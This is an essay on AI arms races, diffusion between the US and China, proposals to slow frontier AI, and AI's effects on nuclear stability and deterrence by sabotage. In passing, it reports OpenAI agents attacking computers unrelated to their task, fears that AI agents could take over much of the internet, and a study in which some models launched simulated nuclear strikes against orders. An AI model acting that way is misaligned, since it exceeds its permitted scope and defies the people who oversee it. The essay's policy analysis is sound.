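Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that governments would hurry whether AI spread slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, a country that falls behind may lack an important capability for years, so each country tries to get it first. If it spreads quickly, each country expects its rivals to have it soon and feels it must race to keep up. Horowitz also expected governments to assume the worst about their rivals because progress in AI is hard to observe.

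The Cold War offers some support for this. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs eventually showed that it had only a handful, but by then the United States was already expanding its own missile force.

AI is in one respect easier to observe than missiles were, because anyone can test a rival's commercial models. Researchers can use such tests to estimate the Chinese lag to within a few months. But public tests don't show how capable unreleased models are, or how well an army has connected a model to its radars and weapons. Officials who want more money can choose their evidence. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that progress can be measured in so many ways, with so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support any story.

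Horowitz's claim about fast diffusion seems to conflict with simple arithmetic. Suppose that being first with a capability is worth *v* dollars a month to a government, that the lead lasts *L* months, and that being first costs *C* dollars more than following. Then:

net value of being first = *vL* − *C*

The government should pay to be first only if it expects the lead to last longer than *C*/*v* months. If being first costs an extra $20 billion (*C*) and each month's lead is worth $1 billion (*v*), the lead has to last more than 20 months. The table applies these invented figures to a lead as long as the American nuclear monopoly, one as long as the average Chinese lag in AI, and one of three months.

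| Length of lead | Value of the lead | Net value if the government pays $20 billion | Net value if it pays $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | $48 billion | $28 billion | $46 billion |
| 7 months | $7 billion | −$13 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 months | $3 billion | −$17 billion | $1 billion |

When the government pays the full $20 billion, shorter leads make the race a bad investment. This is a hopeful effect of rapid diffusion, because two governments that calculated the return correctly would both spend less on trying to be first.

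The last column is closer to the situation in AI, because companies pay for most frontier development and the military pays mainly to adapt what they build. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes these companies as racing for market share and investors' money. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if every defence ministry decided that a seven-month lead was worthless, the companies would keep competing for customers, and their new models would keep reaching both militaries.

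The model also leaves out what a country loses by never adopting a capability. If a rival gets it seven months later and keeps it, a country that refuses to buy it is at a disadvantage for as long as it refuses, not just for seven months. Fast diffusion therefore reduces what a government should pay to be first, but not what it should pay to keep up. Horowitz's claim still holds in this form, though it describes a race to adopt AI more than a race to invent it. The monthly value of a lead also may not be constant. Even a small chance of turning a short lead into a decisive one could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

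Companies largely determine when new models appear, so a military has more control over how fast it fields them. Fielding a model a month sooner is worth as much as adding a month to the lead. Testing looks like a larger sacrifice when the lead is short, since two months of tests would use up 4 percent of a four-year lead but two-thirds of a three-month lead. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and rapid diffusion keeps them closely matched. In the same model, spending more on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

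Militaries with similar models can also try to gain speed by taking people out of decisions. Robert Work asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions, "even if they're bad", faster than its human-machine teams could. Each side could automate more to keep up with the other, and neither would gain a lasting advantage. Scharre compares this to automated trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can impose such a halt on two armies.

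States can also compete on the number of weapons they build. A race to build drones could come closer to Wallace's definition than a race to train models, because governments pay for the drones and each one adds to their spending. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects that superpower status will require investments comparable to those the United States and the Soviet Union made in nuclear weapons. If he is right, AI could still lead to an arms race in the strict sense, but most of the money would go to factories and weapons.

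### The dispute over slowing down

The Pentagon has opposed slowing AI development since at least 2023, when its chief information officer, John Sherman, publicly rejected campaigners' proposal for a six-month pause (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

The 2026 proposal was harder to dismiss because it came from the head of a leading AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps short of a halt: outside evaluators working inside the companies, then limits on the pace of progress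 agreed among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt at agreement with China. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger while letting the United States keep its lead.

Eleven days later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". MeriTalk reports that he also said the American technology industry is "going to stay ahead". He wanted to use its commercial dominance for military purposes. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

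A slowdown would leave the Pentagon with every model it already has, so "disarmament" is a misleading word for it. Stanley's position makes more sense as a claim about relative progress. A slowdown would do serious military harm only if Chinese laboratories kept advancing without new American models to copy and a few months' difference at the frontier mattered in war. The second condition is hard to reconcile with how long the Pentagon takes to build complete systems, and it could use a slowdown to field the models it has. Stanley's confidence that American companies will stay ahead also weakens his case, since a lead that secure could survive a modest delay.

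Amodei has to assume nearly the opposite about Chinese progress, that much of it depends on American models and chips. If American laboratories are seven months ahead and work at half their usual pace for a year, they make six months' worth of progress. Their remaining lead, measured in months of progress at the usual pace, depends on how much Chinese laboratories slow down with them.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Chinese progress during the year | American lead afterwards |
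|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 month |
| Half | 9 months | 4 months |
| All | 6 months | 7 months |

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese AI depends heavily on American work. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. It relies mainly on a calculation by the think tank IFP. American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months, and IFP estimates that distillation closes half of that gap. These figures measure the size of the lag and can't be used to determine which row of the table is right. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

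Delaying releases might set the United States back even less. Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to copy each model, so the true gap might not shrink, and the Pentagon could still have early access. Stanley and Amodei could therefore both support some delays, though for different reasons.

Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and stronger measures against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those measures would increase the American lead and leave more room to slow down. But if China could no longer copy American models, it would also no longer slow down when American laboratories did. If those laboratories started with a 13-month lead and worked at half pace for a year, they would still be seven months ahead even if China didn't slow at all. The danger would be greatest if China stopped relying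 on American models while the lead was still short. Companies have already made distillation harder. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

Rapid diffusion would also limit the harm if China overtook the United States. American companies, which have more compute, could copy Chinese models as Chinese companies now copy American ones. This depends on Chinese laboratories continuing to publish their weights or sell access, which Beijing's new export rules make less certain.

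In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legal speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, though he still considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that he called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, so by Amodei's own estimate the delay would shrink the lead but not let China overtake.

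### Whether diffusion makes limits easier to agree

Governments may be more willing to limit a technology if nobody can keep a lead in it. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In that model, a larger expected advantage for the winner leaves fewer cases in which both countries would rationally accept a limit. Trump's remark implies that the advantage is enormous. If governments instead expected followers to catch up within months, each would give up less by agreeing to slow down.

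The history of nuclear agreements supports the same conclusion. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. China's Global Times made a similar objection to Amodei's September essay, calling it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The accusation is partly fair, since Amodei wants both to slow down and to keep China behind.

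Diffusion also increases the number of parties that must agree to limits on AI weapons. Ferguson thinks such limits are unlikely to work because they require universal compliance, while the models, chips, drone designs and explosives are already widespread and easy to hide. This is a strong argument against banning small autonomous drones, which dozens of countries could make. It is weaker against limits on frontier training, which only a few companies in two countries now do on a large scale. Such a limit could start with the United States and China. Other countries would have to join as they reached the agreed level, but without a more advanced model to copy, they would find it harder to go beyond that level.

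Even two parties need a way to check on each other. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei cites the SALT agreements as a model for a speed limit, but SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China and the United States would each have to let inspectors the other trusted into the laboratories where they keep their most valuable secrets. So far they have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require either country to slow down or admit inspectors.

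## What shared or unequal AI does to strategic stability

Whether or not the United States and China slow AI down, both need to keep a crisis from turning into a nuclear war. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival gains by striking first, even in a crisis. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government sure of that ability can wait for better information when it receives an alarming report. War is still possible, but Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that in a stable relationship a government goes to war only deliberately, over its core interests, and not because it feels pressed to strike first.

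### Superiority as a deterrent and as a threat

Robert Work presented the Third Offset as a way to prevent war. In an interview in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he said he wanted conventional advantages "so evident and strong" that they would deter a large power from fighting a conventional war with the United States. As a base for the offset, the United States would keep at least parity with Russia and China in strategic weapons, a category in which he included nuclear arms and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

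Some of Work's evidence that offsets deter came from the 1950s. He said American tactical nuclear weapons led Soviet planners to redesign their offensive so that armoured groups would break deep into NATO's rear before its leaders could use those weapons. Work counted this as a success because the Soviet Union had taken the threat seriously. But planning a faster war left NATO's leaders less time to decide, which did not improve stability.

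Britain's rivals answered HMS *Dreadnought* by building more warships of their own, and in *Think Bigger*, Jensen (2016) asked why the Third Offset should turn out differently. He thought alliances did more for stability than military hardware did.

A more serious danger is that weapons meant for tanks and ships can also threaten nuclear forces. A network that tracks moving vehicles and hits them within minutes will also work against a truck carrying a nuclear missile. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of journal articles that includes Horowitz's, points out that an attacker might expect its rival to hesitate before using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack, even one that had badly damaged the rival's nuclear force. An attacker who believed this would be less afraid to strike.

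Satellites and communications networks often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If American missiles hit Chinese command links to protect ships near Taiwan, Beijing might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

### Finding missiles and submarines

Countries put nuclear missiles on trucks and submarines to make them harder for an enemy to find and destroy. Horowitz describes how AI could make the trucks easier to find. Drones could watch large areas continuously, and software could combine their video with data from other sensors in nearly real time.

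The attacker also has to pass each location to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive before the truck leaves. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour during a missile's half-hour flight can end up anywhere within 20 kilometres, a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker would therefore have to track every truck continuously and correct every missile's course in flight, while the defender tried to hide the trucks.

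Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 | 0.003 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher will still probably leave at least one intact. In reality the chances are not independent, because a fault in the tracking network could save many launchers at once, and a successful attack on the defender's command system could keep many from firing.

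A defending government that might lose 90 of its 100 launchers in an afternoon will not be much reassured that ten would probably survive. It may take drastic precautions long before anyone could disarm it. Tracking its launchers could therefore raise the risk of war even if the tracking were too poor to win one.

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Navies could place sensors in the narrow waters that submarines have to cross, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to train AI to track targets better than people do. But underwater drones have small batteries and communicate poorly through seawater. Watching even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors.

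Horowitz says the danger would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. AI has done so in at least one field, mathematics. In a 2017 survey he cites, researchers expected, on average, that AI would need about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, but it already produces major results. Batteries and undersea communications have not exceeded expectations in a comparable way, and their limits currently protect submarines.

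### A lasting lead, a brief lead and parity

The incentives in a crisis depend on how long each side expects the American lead in AI to last.

| Incentive | Lasting American lead | Brief American lead | Rough parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To strike first | Grows on both sides if the rival's forces become easy to find | Greatest for the United States just before the lead closes | Low if both arsenals can hide, high if neither can |
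| To disperse or automate nuclear forces | Strong for the rival | Strong for the rival, which will prefer quick measures | Depends on how exposed each arsenal is |
| To wait | Weak for the rival unless it can protect its arsenal | Strong for the rival, weak for the United States | Strong if both arsenals are secure |

The lasting lead that an offset strategy seeks gives the rival the strongest reasons to adopt dangerous nuclear practices. The rival could adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles. It could also give field commanders advance authority to fire, in case an attack cuts them off from their leaders. Both measures make a disarming strike less attractive but make an accidental war more likely. Extra submarines and decoys would be safer, but they take years to build.

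If a country's lead in AI is brief, its rival can expect to improve its own position by waiting. A leading country that could disarm its rival this year but not next year would have a reason to act now. But a lead of a few months would usually close before the United States could exploit it, except perhaps by hacking a rival's nuclear command system.

Leaders' beliefs about the length of the AI lead can matter as much as its actual length. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was ahead of China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most tests of public models suggest a shorter lead. A president who overestimates the lead may take more risks in a crisis, and Chinese officials who believe him may take more precautions.

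The effect of equal AI on stability depends on whether missiles can still be hidden. If AI made missiles easy to find and both countries had it, each would have a reason to fire first. If hiding remains easier than finding, as it seems to be for now, similar AI on both sides does little harm. The same AI would also be more dangerous to the smaller arsenal. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher has a 12 percent chance of destroying all of them if the defender has 20, and almost no chance if the defender has 100. China, which has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, would therefore have more to fear from good tracking, even if both countries had it.

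### Faster war, false alarms and over-trust

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war even if it doesn't help any country locate another's missiles. If both sides fight at machine speed, leaders may fear losing a conventional war before they can consider using nuclear weapons, and may loosen their control over those weapons in advance. Horowitz notes, however, that nuclear planners already prepare for sudden conventional defeat.

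In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, which, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Neither system used machine learning. An AI system would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones.

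Petrov's doubts made statistical sense. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a real attack is one in a million, and that a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand, and the same alarm would be about 91 percent likely to be real. A false alarm is therefore much harder to dismiss in a crisis, even though the system is just as reliable.

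False alarms happen in crises. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the edge of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off intruder alerts across the region, but an airfield in Wisconsin sounded the alarm for war instead. An officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

Better software could reduce such errors, and it might also detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to check. But people may trust a machine over their own judgment, a habit called automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz cites, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

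Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Rapid progress in AI could keep armed forces from reaching that last stage, because officers learn a model's faults by using it, and a new model with different faults arrives within months.

Language models also have a mixed record in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which five models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. These were games with models that are now old, and no government has proposed to let such a model decide, but bad advice can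 still do harm if a tired officer trusts it. A Chinese model distilled from an American one, or trained on its answers, could also share some of its tendencies, so both sides' advisers might misjudge a crisis in the same way.

### Horowitz on confidence in retaliation

Horowitz mainly argues that a state's confidence in its second strike will determine how much risk it takes with AI. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may put unreliable software into its nuclear forces to gain speed, while one that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States.

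If this is right, a very successful American offset would be partly self-defeating. As American forces became better at finding Chinese or Russian missiles, those countries would have more reason to automate their response, and an error in their software could kill Americans.

He also reviews the case that AI won't make nuclear war more likely. Armed forces want weapons that work and test them strictly, leaders want to keep control of escalation, and tired or angry people make fatal mistakes that software might prevent. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This case is fairly persuasive for nuclear weapons but weaker for the conventional systems that could threaten them, since the Pentagon now treats slow testing as a risk in itself.

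Horowitz admits that the evidence does not allow a strong empirical claim, "or even a weak one", about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Russia is his best example, but it is ambiguous. It has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in the Poseidon torpedo, while the US Air Force wanted a crew aboard its B-21 bomber. Although Russia has a very large nuclear arsenal, Horowitz attributes its interest to its weaker conventional forces. He also argues that autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers, which would explain the Russian case equally well. China is an autocracy with a much smaller arsenal, so both arguments imply that it should be tempted to automate, yet it has publicly endorsed human control. Such a promise is easy to make, so it is only mild evidence against his arguments.

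So far the Pentagon has been in no hurry to adopt AI for nuclear uses. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, which revisits their 2024 article, Scharre and Depp (2026) found that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers. They also saw modest progress towards agreement among nuclear powers on human control. The Pentagon's slow pace fits what Horowitz expected of a country with a secure second strike, though it may have had more urgent uses for AI during the war with Iran.

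### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to deter countries from trying to build superintelligence, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. If a country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would first sabotage the project secretly, then attack it openly through computer networks, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. If every country expected this, none would make the attempt.

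Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that the clearest reason for sabotage would be a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI entirely on their own. They consider such a project an easy target because its data centres would cost billions of dollars, give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and depend on fragile supply chains.

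A rival would first have to notice the project, and it could see large data centres but not new algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might mistake a national cloud-computing service for a bid for dominance, or miss a real bid. If it was unsure and thought a breakthrough could come quickly, it would have to either wait and risk being dominated or attack and risk starting a needless war.

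The point at which sabotage becomes justified is also hard to identify. AI already does much of the work at Anthropic under human direction, and there may be no clear point when assistance becomes full automation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the US power grid. But an AI project could cross its limit in secret, while everyone would notice a grid shutdown.

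Sabotage also can't remove a capability that many people already have. Bombing a data centre does not delete copies of a model stored elsewhere, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. This objection does not defeat MAIM, which is meant to stop the next model, but diffusion makes that harder too. Several American companies are nearly level in AI, so an attacker who stopped only one of them would gain little.

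If China managed to set all the American laboratories back by nine months when they were three months ahead, it would lead by six months. The United States would then have a reason to sabotage Chinese laboratories in return.

Rapid diffusion makes sabotage less necessary, because neither country has much reason to fear being dominated if the gap between them stays small. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts this, and counts stealing a model as a form of sabotage because theft narrows the gap. MAIM therefore matters most if diffusion fails and one country starts to pull away.

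In that situation the threat could become very dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better defences could make secret sabotage impossible, leaving missile attacks as the only credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and Iran were at war five months after Hendrycks and Khoja wrote. The two writers concede that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models.

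The best defence of MAIM is that these dangers come from the race and would exist without it, while MAIM at least adds inspections and clearer warnings. Its proponents also think governments would not accept inspections unless they felt threatened. That may be true, but the inspections and warnings would then provide most of the stability, and the threat of sabotage would mainly be a way to get them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the arrangement, as proposed, is unlikely to be effective or stable.

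### Measures that do not depend on who leads

A country could instead prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets the most advanced AI first. They base the idea on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A government that expects to survive a surprise has less reason to attack to prevent one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances to resilience. This approach suits rapid diffusion better than MAIM does, because it still works when several countries have the technology.

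Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants, such as sharing information, inviting observers and agreeing on rules for encounters between their forces. Sixty countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement under which the American and Soviet navies notified each other of certain movements. When a drone causes damage through a software fault, its owner may struggle to convince anyone that it was an accident, and an established way to explain what happened would help. But governments may hesitate to share details that could help a rival improve its systems.

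In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government appears to have withdrawn from that commitment, and in June 2026 Scharre and Depp still called it a valuable first step. At their Washington summit that September, Trump and Xi agreed to create the channel for AI incidents and to build what the White House called a relationship of "strategic stability", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

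Presidents Trump and Xi seem to have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons, but the written statements from the meeting left it out, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in which Xi said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

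Monitoring would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. But no instrument can show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking. The United States and Russia also have less practice checking on each other than they used to, because New START, the treaty that limited their nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

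A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches is still useful because it gives officers and officials a reason to object if someone proposes an automatic system. Countries that never needed such a system can make this promise most easily. As Horowitz points out, governments that fear losing their leaders in a sudden attack have the most reason to want automatic retaliation, and so the least reason to sign.
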